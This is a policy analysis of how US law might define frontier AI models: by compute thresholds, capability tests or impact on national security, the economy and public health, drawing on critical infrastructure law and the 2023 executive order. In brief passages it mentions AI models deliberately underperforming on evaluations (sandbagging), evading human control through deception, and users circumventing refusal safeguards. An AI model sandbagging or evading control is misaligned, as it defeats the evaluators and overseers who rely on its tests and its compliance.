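# Defining frontier AI models by their impact on national security, economic security and public health

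## What a legal definition of a frontier model has to do

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models of its time, so the set of frontier models changes as developers release new ones. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. They are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can then adapt to many tasks. The European Union, California and New York have enacted special duties for the developers of frontier models, including reporting serious incidents.

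Every law on frontier models needs to define which models it covers. Most lawmakers so far have defined them by the amount of computation used to train them. Lawmakers could also define them by how well they perform, or by the harm they could do to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. A definition based on potential harm is called an impact-based definition.

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a 2023 US executive order, would take about 10,000 of those chips a year. A compute threshold is a legal line set at an amount of computation like this one, and a capability threshold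 is a line set at a level of performance on specified tasks or tests.

Developers need to know whether a law applies to them before they can obey it, and officials need to know before they can enforce it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says that when neither can tell, some companies spend money on duties they do not have, while others wrongly assume they are exempt or do too little, and face penalties. The public is also harmed through litigation, higher enforcement costs and weaker protection. Leaving the decision to each company does not solve the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an earlier New York rule on AI and warns that if companies alone decide whether they are covered, most may never identify themselves as covered.

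A clear test can still cover the wrong models. If it covers too many, startups and academics bear costs for models that add little risk, and regulators have to spread their staff across all of them. If it covers too few, a dangerous model reaches the public without scrutiny. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, thought it entirely plausible that one threshold would make both errors at once, in which case raising or lowering it would reduce one error but worsen the other. Developers will also react to the threshold. Toner and Fist, in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

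### Three invented models

Three invented models make these errors concrete. They are deliberately awkward cases; among ordinary general-purpose models, computation and ability mostly rise together.

Model A is a general-purpose model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. It is no better at hazardous tasks than older models that the public already uses. Model B is a small biology model trained with 5×10^23 FLOP, mostly on biological sequence data such as genomes, and it is strong at one hazardous task. Model C is a system of agents, which are programs in which a model plans and carries out work with software tools. Its builder used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each of these models took 3×10^25 FLOP to train. Together, the agents are strong at finding software flaws.

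| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | General-purpose model | Specialised biology model | System of agents |
| Training compute | 2×10^26 FLOP | 5×10^23 FLOP | 3×10^25 FLOP for each model |
| Approximate compute cost, at the 2024 rate in Heim and Koessler | $140 million | $350,000 | $21 million for each model |
| Hazardous ability | No more than older public models | Strong at one biological task | Strong at finding software flaws |
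| Above 10^26 FLOP? | Yes | No | No |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only Model A, the least concerning model. Four of the models inside Model C would together pass 10^26 FLOP, but a threshold applied to each model separately doesn't count their combined compute.

### From compute to impact

Training compute can serve as a proxy for risk because a chain of correlations, described by Heim and Koessler, connects the two. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its errors on the training task. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and better performance with greater risk. The relation between compute and loss is regular enough that researchers describe it with scaling laws. The other relations are looser. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Lawmakers can define frontier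 models by compute, capability or risk, or they can wait until after a model's release and use its impact.

Compute is the easiest of these to determine, and developers know it earliest. Training runs are expensive, so companies estimate the total in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. A law can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting the unfinished model from theft. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the design. There is still some ambiguity about what to count. Heim and Koessler would include only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent. California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

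Training compute is not closely tied to harm. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Compute thresholds are even less suited to specialised biology tools. These tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more, so a threshold low enough to cover Model B could also cover a great many harmless projects. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, followed by closer examination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also advises against using a compute threshold alone.

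Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about. A definition based on a test of hazardous biological skills would exclude Model A and include Model B, whatever each had cost to train. But evaluators can run the test only after a model has been trained, which is too late for any rule about how to train it. The results are also open to dispute. Evaluators use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour. A small change in the wording of a question can change the answer, and failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. Developers can choose tests that favour their models, and either they or the model itself may deliberately hold back its performance, known as sandbagging.

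The two analyses differ on whether outsiders can check the results. Heim and Koessler consider capability harder to verify than compute, since testers may need sensitive access to the model. The California report notes that outsiders can sometimes repeat an evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. Whether outsiders can test a model depends largely on how it is released. Anyone can test the open-weight models inside Model C, but only people the developer admits can test an unreleased model.

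A model's risk also depends on who would misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with an attack. Model C's search for software flaws, for example, could help an attacker break in or help the software's owner fix them. A definition based on risk could exclude a highly capable model that is demonstrably safe, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* counts as the main advantage of this approach. It could also require officials to reclassify an unchanged model because defences had improved or new attackers had appeared. People can estimate risk before training, but they rely on expert judgement because they have little historical data and a vast number of scenarios to consider. Heim and Koessler consider such estimates the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards, but still too immature to settle which safeguards are needed.

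A definition based on actual impact needs no proxy, but impact can be observed only after release, too late to trigger a duty to test the model beforehand. Even then, the information is scattered. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who runs it, and the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, cited in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, gave developers an average score of just 15 percent for disclosure about downstream impact. The California report suggests the number of commercial users as one possible measure, much as the EU applies stricter rules to online platforms with 45 million monthly users. But that number measures how widely a model is used, and a widely used model may do little damage. Reports of harmful incidents, like those American agencies collect on vaccines and aircraft, would be a closer measure of impact.

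For these reasons, an impact-based legal definition usually requires someone to predict harm. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends starting from the purpose of the rule, with capability tests if the aim is to prevent misuse and measures of impact if the aim is to limit large-scale disruption. It then considers how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the chosen metric and whether outsiders can verify it. California's legislature has told the Department of Technology to weigh similar points when recommending changes to the state's definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The need to determine coverage early and easily favours compute.

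### An early definition by potential harm

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed one of the early impact-based definitions. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such abilities were helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and using deception to escape human control.

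They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the duties they had in mind, such as risk assessment, come before anyone knows what a model can do. They therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify. Model A would probably count if it advanced the state of the art, at least until tests gave good reason to think it harmless. Model B would not count, because they excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, which they thought more targeted laws would suit better. Toner and Fist treated the same problem as an open question. Model C is harder to place. The models inside the system might qualify, because a foundation model counts if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk in a narrow field, but the definition does not address the system itself. Sexton points to the same gap in current law, where rules for models do not cover agent systems,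 which carry risks of their own.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. An official would have to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the law applies, but much of the law's purpose is to find that out. Some of the group would have preferred to define the frontier by novelty, as development that aims at new and broad capabilities. Toner and Fist also thought this more feasible. They noted that a definition by risk would in time include models far behind the state of the art, which most people would not call "frontier".

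In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues looked for a more exact definition. An expert regulator could keep and revise a list of dangerous capabilities, but might lengthen it year after year until it burdened ordinary developers. A legislature could restrain the regulator by naming factors to consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm, though those estimates would be difficult and contentious. Regulation could cover only models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe, but a new algorithm or better data can make a model riskier in ways that a simple comparison misses. The simplest option was a compute threshold, for example 10^26 FLOP. None of these options fully satisfied them, but compute was the most workable test they could find for use before training, even though they had started from harm.

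### Who writes the definition

A legislature can put a definition in a statute or empower an agency to write one in a regulation. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. An agency usually has more technical expertise and can amend its text more easily. Many American schemes combine the two. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the federal pesticide statute, in which Congress defined "pest" to include any organism that the head of the responsible agency declares to be one.

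Regulations are quicker to change than statutes, but the process is still slow. Agencies normally have to publish a proposal and respond to public comments, which Van Arsdale and Frazier report takes an average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, and Congress can set a faster procedure. Sometimes updating the number in a definition is not enough. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration repeatedly raised the threshold as ordinary computers improved, but eventually the unit itself stopped being useful, and the controls were largely ineffective for several years.

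On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* took away some of American agencies' freedom to interpret vague statutes. For four decades, under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently. Now judges must find the best reading themselves. They can still conclude that Congress meant to give the agency discretion, in which case the court determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

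A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's reading under *Chevron*. Today, a court that found the statute gave the department no discretion would choose the better reading itself.

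The same thing could happen to a statute on AI models that "pose a serious risk to public health", if Congress left the phrase unexplained and an agency issued a list of test scores that satisfied it. A judge might decide that such an open phrase implies that the agency has discretion. But *Loper Bright* gives limited guidance on such grants, and the cases it cites on the point are less instructive than lawyers had hoped, according to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Congress could remove most of the doubt by directing a named official in the statute to define the term and keep the definition up to date.

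Early results fit this advice. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling and found that courts agreed with the agency's interpretation in 52. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had delegated discretion, but 4 of the 19 in which it found the statute unambiguous. Both groups are small, and the judges' own findings determined which group a case fell into, so the figures cannot show how much an express delegation would improve an agency's chances.

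The scope of the delegation also matters, because permission to update a compute threshold may not include permission to replace it with a capability test. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance, and choosing which AI models to regulate could be such a matter. But a very broad grant would let unelected officials decide which models the law covers. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that confines future updates to the most advanced models, or to those that materially increase the risk of a named harm. Wording about harm can therefore be useful in a statute even when it is too vague to sort one model from another, because it limits how the agency may define the models covered.

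## The critical infrastructure law that supplied the wording

The usual American phrase for harm on a national scale comes from the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Section 1016(e) of the act, now codified at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), defines critical infrastructure, a category that includes energy, water and financial systems. Systems and assets are critical if they are "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would cause a "debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety". Such an impact on any one of these interests is enough. The 2023 executive order on dual-use foundation models and Senator Mark Warner's AI bill both reuse this list of interests.

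A 1998 directive from President Clinton used a narrower definition, covering only systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". The 2001 wording has since spread well beyond its original purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). One variant appears in the federal sentencing guidelines for computer crimes, and another defines the parts of the electric grid over which the Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders. People drafting rules for AI could therefore use a phrase that agencies and companies already knew.

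The 2001 definition covers a power station because people would suffer if it stopped working, whereas the AI versions cover a model because people could suffer if someone used it. Suppose hospitals and banks came to depend on Model A, the large model that is no better at hazardous tasks than older public ones. An outage could then do enough damage to make Model A critical infrastructure, even though its use would add little danger. Few people outside its laboratory would notice if Model B, the small biology model, vanished, but someone could misuse its one hazardous skill.

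The 2001 definition also does not depend on likelihood. Officials consider what would happen if a dam were lost, without having to estimate how likely that is. The 2023 order, by contrast, refers to a serious risk, which normally means probability as well as damage.

### Turning the phrase into lists

The phrase alone did not separate vital infrastructure from the rest. In 2003, the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a database of 160 key assets. It then asked the states for nominations, and by 2006 the database held 77,069 entries, including nuclear power plants, dams, petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's inspector general found many entries of no obvious importance and no assurance that the truly critical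 assets were included. Some of the criticism rested on a disputed view of the database's purpose. *Critical Infrastructure*, an earlier Congressional Research Service report, noted that many critics assumed the database was, or should be, a list of the nation's most critical assets.

In 2007, Congress told DHS to maintain the database and a separate, classified list of systems and assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. The department compiles that list through its National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which began in 2006. States and federal agencies nominate assets, and for each one they develop a realistic scenario and estimate its consequences. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the four criteria for the list. An asset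 normally has to meet at least two.

| Consequence | How the program counts it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt deaths | Deaths that follow immediately and directly from the event, leaving out injuries, illnesses and ailments that become life-threatening later | Higher for Level 1 than Level 2 |
| Economic loss | Direct and indirect costs in the first year, such as evacuation, replacing the asset and disruption to its customers, with no monetary value for deaths | Higher for Level 1 than Level 2 |
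| Mass evacuation | How long residents of much of a city would have to leave because of the loss of the infrastructure, not counting commuters or tourists | Higher for Level 1 than Level 2 |
| National security | Severe damage to the country's national security capabilities | No separate thresholds for the two levels |

Level 1 covers the assets whose loss would do the most damage. The assistant secretary in charge set the original thresholds to identify infrastructure whose destruction would have effects similar to those of September 11 or Hurricane Katrina. The exact figures are not public because DHS marks them "for official use only".

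These criteria are narrower than the statute. They measure harm to "national public health" by counting immediate deaths, which leaves out most of the harm from a slow epidemic. If a rule for AI models copied this criterion and someone used Model B to help start an outbreak, the rule might exclude victims who fell ill and died weeks later.

Until 2009, DHS applied the consequence criteria only to Level 1. For Level 2 it generally measured capacity, such as the daily ridership of a transit system or the number of people a water utility served. Capacity was a proxy for harm, much as training compute is for AI models. But the measures differed between sectors, so officials could not easily compare a water utility with an office building. Assets also moved on and off the Level 2 list from year to year, while Level 1 stayed relatively stable. To make assets easier to compare and the list more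 stable, the department switched Level 2 to the same four consequences as Level 1, with lower thresholds.

After the switch, the list shrank from more than 3,000 entries in 2009 to fewer than 2,000 in 2011, and energy's share fell from 18.3 percent to 2.7 percent. The criteria may not explain all of this, because DHS also began to group connected facilities into single entries. The Federal Emergency Management Agency counted listed assets when it divided up preparedness grants. GAO calculated that a change of just two Level 2 assets per city would alter the relative risk scores of at least 5 of the 31 cities that received urban security grants in 2012.

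DHS soon had to make exceptions. Officials pointed out that a collapse of the financial system would be a national catastrophe but would probably cause few immediate deaths or evacuations. From 2010, an asset could qualify on economic loss alone if the loss met the Level 1 threshold. DHS also wrote special criteria for food and agriculture, where a single infected animal could start an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The number of listed assets in that sector more than doubled, but the selection was so inconsistent from year to year that DHS began to reconsider the criteria. Another exception covered assets under a specific, credible threat, whatever the consequences of losing them. GAO warned that such exceptions could make sectors harder to compare, and found that DHS had never validated its approach. DHS later commissioned the outside review that GAO recommended.

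### The greatest-risk list of 2013

In February 2013, President Obama ordered a second list, this time for cyberattacks. Executive Order 13636, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), repeats the 2001 definition and adds a stricter test. Section 9 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects" on any of the same three interests. "Catastrophic" is a higher bar than "debilitating", though "could reasonably" requires less certainty than "would". The secretary had to update the list every year and use "consistent, objective criteria", which the order left the department to devise.

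The order also required the secretary to notify each owner confidentially and explain the decision, and it let owners ask for reconsideration. A company therefore did not need to interpret "catastrophic" to find out whether it was on the list. This approach works only if officials already know which companies to look at, and they might never learn of a developer training an unannounced model.

A mistaken listing also did an owner fairly little harm. The order gave listed owners priority for security clearances and encouraged them to join a voluntary security program, although regulators had to consider the list when deciding whether their own rules were adequate. A law that placed heavy duties on AI developers would make mistakes more harmful and appeals more important. The order would have been a poor fit for AI models because the secretary could not list commercial information technology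 products or consumer information technology services. This would probably have excluded a model on general sale, even if much of the economy depended on it.

### What auditors found in 2022

GAO reviewed the prioritization program again in a report also titled *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). By then the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, ran the program. In May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, including 88 at Level 1. The list had grown by a net of only 38 assets since fiscal year 2018, although states had nominated 421 over the same period. CISA rejected most of the nominations, mainly for technical reasons such as too little evidence of the economic loss or that deaths would be "prompt". No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had submitted nominations or updates in any year since 2017.

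Few of the people GAO interviewed relied on the list. Three of 12 CISA field advisers used it, to a limited degree, and one of six state homeland security agencies used it regularly. None of the officials responsible for the four sectors in the review did. GAO selected its interviewees, so these proportions may not hold nationally, but officials consistently doubted the list's accuracy and thought its criteria were out of date.

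One field adviser said that all the consequence estimates were subjective, "a total guess", and saw no way for CISA to validate them. Headquarters responded that field staff did not have to check the estimates, only whether the assets were still operating under similar conditions. Some states had told GAO years earlier that they lacked the expertise to model how complex systems would fail. The program still had some value, because CISA staff used the list to find vulnerable sites in the path of an approaching hurricane, and a senior official said the work had taught the agency a great deal about what would happen if particular assets failed.

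The criteria were worst at capturing damage spread across many assets. The failure of one large power transformer might not meet the thresholds, but an attacker who exploited the same flaw in several at once could cause regional or national damage. States could nominate groups of facilities only if a single event could disrupt the whole group, whereas cyberattacks often hit many organisations over a longer period. Compute thresholds miss Model C, the system of agents, for a similar reason.

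CISA reviewed the thresholds after the audit and decided by March 2024 that they were appropriate. Its guidance for fiscal year 2025 includes cyber-driven events among the scenarios states can use, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

### From assets to functions

Before the audit, officials had begun to look beyond individual assets. DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* (2018) recommended exploring a "more functions-based approach" to the list under the 2013 order. The next year, CISA (2019) released the first set of national critical functions, 55 in all, including supplying water, distributing electricity and providing medical care. The definition on the agency's page, *National Critical Functions*, keeps the three-part wording but replaces "incapacity or destruction" with "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". The definition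 can therefore include a service that keeps running but produces the wrong results.

CISA breaks each function down into systems and then into assets. Supplying water, for example, depends on public water systems, which depend on treatment plants. This breakdown helps officials see connections that the older list missed. Water officials told GAO that the list had been no help in preparing for a major hurricane in 2017, because it could include a hospital but omit its water system, and the hospital would have to evacuate without water.

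The auditors considered the new framework a logical development, but most of the people they interviewed had little involvement in it, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals. The auditors also found no documented plan for it. GAO still listed its recommendation on this as open in July 2025, when CISA was checking the framework against an executive order from President Trump that called for state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness.

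A 2024 presidential memorandum directed CISA to compile another list, this time of "systemically important entities", organisations that control infrastructure whose disruption could do cascading harm to the same three interests. The list is not public, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA in the Drivers Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*. In November 2026, Starks reported in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that the agency had picked out about 100 vital companies.

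### How far the comparison holds

Officials assessing infrastructure have advantages they would lack with a new AI model. A refinery already exists, and its operator knows what it produces and who buys it. Past disasters also provide evidence about failures. In 2008, Hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries and disrupted the national supply of certain petrochemicals, which convinced DHS that it needed to identify groups of facilities as well as single ones. The section of the PATRIOT Act that defines critical infrastructure also established a national centre to simulate it, and authorised $20 million for its work in 2002. Even with this help, officials struggled to produce estimates their colleagues trusted.

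A new model has no operating history, and its developer cannot know all the uses that people will find for it. The harm also depends on how much the model adds to what its users could already do. The prioritization program could mostly ignore who the attacker was, because the flood damage from a broken dam doesn't depend on who broke it, but an official assessing Model C would have to consider who was using it.

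AI models are easier to study than dams in one respect, because testers can run a copy of a model against a simulated computer network many times before its release, but they can't destroy a working dam to measure the flood. These tests would show how well Model C finds and exploits flaws. To judge its effect on national security or the economy, officials would still need a scenario like those in the infrastructure program, with a particular attacker, a target and an estimate of the damage.

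## The 2023 executive order on "dual-use foundation models"

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful AI models, write guidelines for testing the models, and report on the risks and benefits of releasing them openly. It used the term "dual-use foundation model" in all three tasks. "Dual-use" normally describes goods with both civilian and military uses, such as certain chemicals and machine tools.

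Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model by five conditions. The model's training data is broad, and its training generally relies on self-supervision. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, and people can apply it in many different contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Only this last condition concerns harm. A model has to meet all five, so a small or specialised model can fall outside the definition however dangerous it is.

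### Conditions on the model's design

The order does not specify how broad the training data must be. A language model trained on much of the web would clearly meet this requirement, while a model trained only on genomes probably would not. Self-supervision means a model learns by predicting parts of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. The word "generally" allows for models that developers also train in other ways, such as on people's ratings of their answers.

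Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. "Tens of billions" could mean 20 billion or more, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took the minimum to be 10 billion. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives an example of how quickly this condition became outdated. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which did not exist when Biden signed the order, has 8 billion parameters and so falls outside the definition, but it beat Llama 2 70B, an older model with 70 billion, on several benchmarks.

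Size is an even poorer guide for other kinds of model. Some biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA sequences, have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA also noted that people were making sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, using open-weight models with well under 10 billion parameters.

### The condition on harm

The definition covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous performance. People can modify a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of new data) or by merging it with other models, and both usually take far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. A developer therefore could not show that a model fell outside the definition by testing only the version it planned to release. The order does not specify how much money, skill or time an "easy"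 modification can take, or who must be able to make it. Anyone can modify an open-weight model on their own machines, whereas the developer of a closed model can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, or can check the data they use.

The model, modified or not, must then show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk". The order does not specify whether "high" means better than a beginner, an expert or an earlier model. It also does not define "serious" by a number of deaths, an amount of money or a probability. This wording does not require the model to add anything to what people can already do, so a model that gave accurate instructions for a dangerous procedure could meet the condition even if a library book contained the same instructions.

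The interests at risk come from the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, and the order adds three examples of how a model could threaten them:

- It could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
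- It could permit the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

To apply the example about weapons, an evaluator has to compare how far non-experts would get with and without the model. In 2024, NTIA called the loss of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk that would probably require abilities beyond those of any known system. None of the examples is specifically economic, although a large cyberattack could do great economic damage. The list is introduced by "such as", so other harms can count, but the order gives no guidance on judging them.

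Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still counts even if its developer has added technical measures to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Users can sometimes get around these measures with carefully worded prompts, and they can remove them from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. The provision prevents a company from escaping the definition by adding a weak filter, but it also puts a closely guarded model in the same category as an unprotected one, even if the guarded model poses much less risk to the public. A developer who left hazardous material out of the training data might have a better case for exclusion, since the model would lack the dangerous ability, unless someone could easily restore it.

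### The figures used for reporting

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. The companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of red-team tests. The secretary also had to define and regularly update the "technical conditions" that made a model subject to reporting, in consultation with the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

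Until the secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order counted both integer (whole-number) and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the thresholds by using a different number format.

These placeholders let the duty take effect before anyone had found a way to apply the definition's condition on harm. A company cannot tell from a model's specifications how much the finished model will help someone make a weapon, and the duty covered planned training, before there was a model to test.

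The order does not explain either number. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold earlier in 2023, but the order cites no source for its figure. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, which fits the smaller amounts of compute they need.

The order also required reports on large computing clusters, initially those with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and fast connections between machines in one data centre. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes and 10^26 in about 12 days. Real training runs are slower because chips do not always work at their maximum rate.

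Section 4.2 also used the same method for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told the secretary to propose rules requiring the companies to report foreign customers training large models that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Until the secretary set technical conditions for such models, the order defined them as models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of roughly the kind described above.

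### Sorting the three models

The definition and the reporting figures produce almost opposite results for the three invented models.

| | Definition in section 3(k) | Interim figures in section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, the large general-purpose model | Probably excluded, because it adds no hazardous ability | Included, because it exceeds 10^26 operations |
| Model B, the small biology model | Probably excluded, because its data and uses are narrow and it may have too few parameters | Included, because it exceeds 10^23 operations on mainly biological data |
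| Model C, the system of agents | The system is excluded, but the models inside it might qualify | Excluded, because each model is below 10^26 operations |

Model A might still meet the definition. If older public models already perform well at a hazardous task, Model A might too, and section 3(k) makes no exception for a model that is only as dangerous as others. To show convincingly that Model A falls outside the definition, its developer would have to test it, and perhaps modified versions of it.

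Model B meets the condition on harm most clearly, but it fails at least two of the others. Its training compute does not determine its parameter count, since a developer can use the same compute to train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. If Model B has fewer than 10 billion parameters, that alone would exclude it on NTIA's reading.

Model C is hard to classify because section 3(k) refers to an "AI model", which the order defines separately from an "AI system". The models inside Model C are general-purpose and probably large enough, and finding software flaws is close to one of the order's examples. But the system's strength may come from how its builder connected the models and gave them tools. The order does not specify whether this counts as modifying a model.

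### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security conducted a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September, it proposed a rule to create a regular reporting system, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

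The proposed rule repeats the definition from section 3(k), including the sentence on safeguards, but does not use it to decide who must report. A company, university or individual would have to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. Anyone with a sufficiently powerful computing cluster would also have to notify the bureau. The bureau would then send questions about dual-use foundation models, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. Model A's developer would have to send a notice even if it was confident that the model was harmless. The rule does not explain how the developer should then answer questions about a category to which its model might not belong.

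The bureau counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations, and its definition of training included fine-tuning. It proposed no new compute threshold for models, and left models trained primarily on biological sequence data to a separate survey. Model B's developer would therefore not have had to send the quarterly notices.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. All or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less compute than the model threshold, so the rule was mainly a way to learn about the next generation.

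The bureau's authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support national defence, so much of the bureau's explanation concerned military supply. It wanted to know whether new models would be reliable enough for military equipment, whether they would be secure against tampering, and whether an adversary could misuse them. It asked for test results on biological weapons and hacking, but proposed no measure of a serious risk to public health or the economy.

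### NTIA's report on open weights

The order directed NTIA to examine dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and recommend what the government should do about them. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024.

NTIA assessed marginal risk, the additional risk that open release creates. A risk had to meet three conditions to count as marginal. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater with dual-use foundation models than with other technology, including smaller AI models and search engines. And it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models that people could already download, because nobody can reliably recall weights after release. This approach supplied the comparison missing from most of section 3(k), but it could also make each new model look acceptable because the previous one was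 almost as dangerous. NTIA said that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to release another.

The report concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released dangerous models. To gain time, it proposed testing the leading closed models for early signs of what open models would later be able to do. It called the interval before open models caught up the "policymaking runway".

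An appendix shows how officials might turn the order's example about weapons into a test. Evaluators would ask how much expertise a person needed to make a particular weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate to the knowledge of an average adult, and where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider limiting access to certain models or to the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government could choose not to act. NTIA offered this to illustrate the process and did not endorse particular thresholds, but the example is more specific than anything in the order about what "substantially lowering the barrier" might mean.

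The report listed ten factors that officials could consider in a future definition, including compute, training data quality, the number of people using or affected by a model, and the model's results on particular tasks. Like Heim and Koessler, it described compute as useful for a first filter. It also recommended discussing sufficiently capable biological design tools of any size alongside dual-use foundation models, which would include Model B even though it falls outside the definition.

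### NIST's draft guidelines

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the definition for voluntary guidance. In July 2024, its US AI Safety Institute issued the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as AI 800-1. The draft quotes section 3(k) and then groups all the interests in it under the heading "public safety". This makes the text easier to read but removes the distinction between damage to the economy, to health and to national security, so a developer following the draft would not have to decide which of these interests a model threatened.

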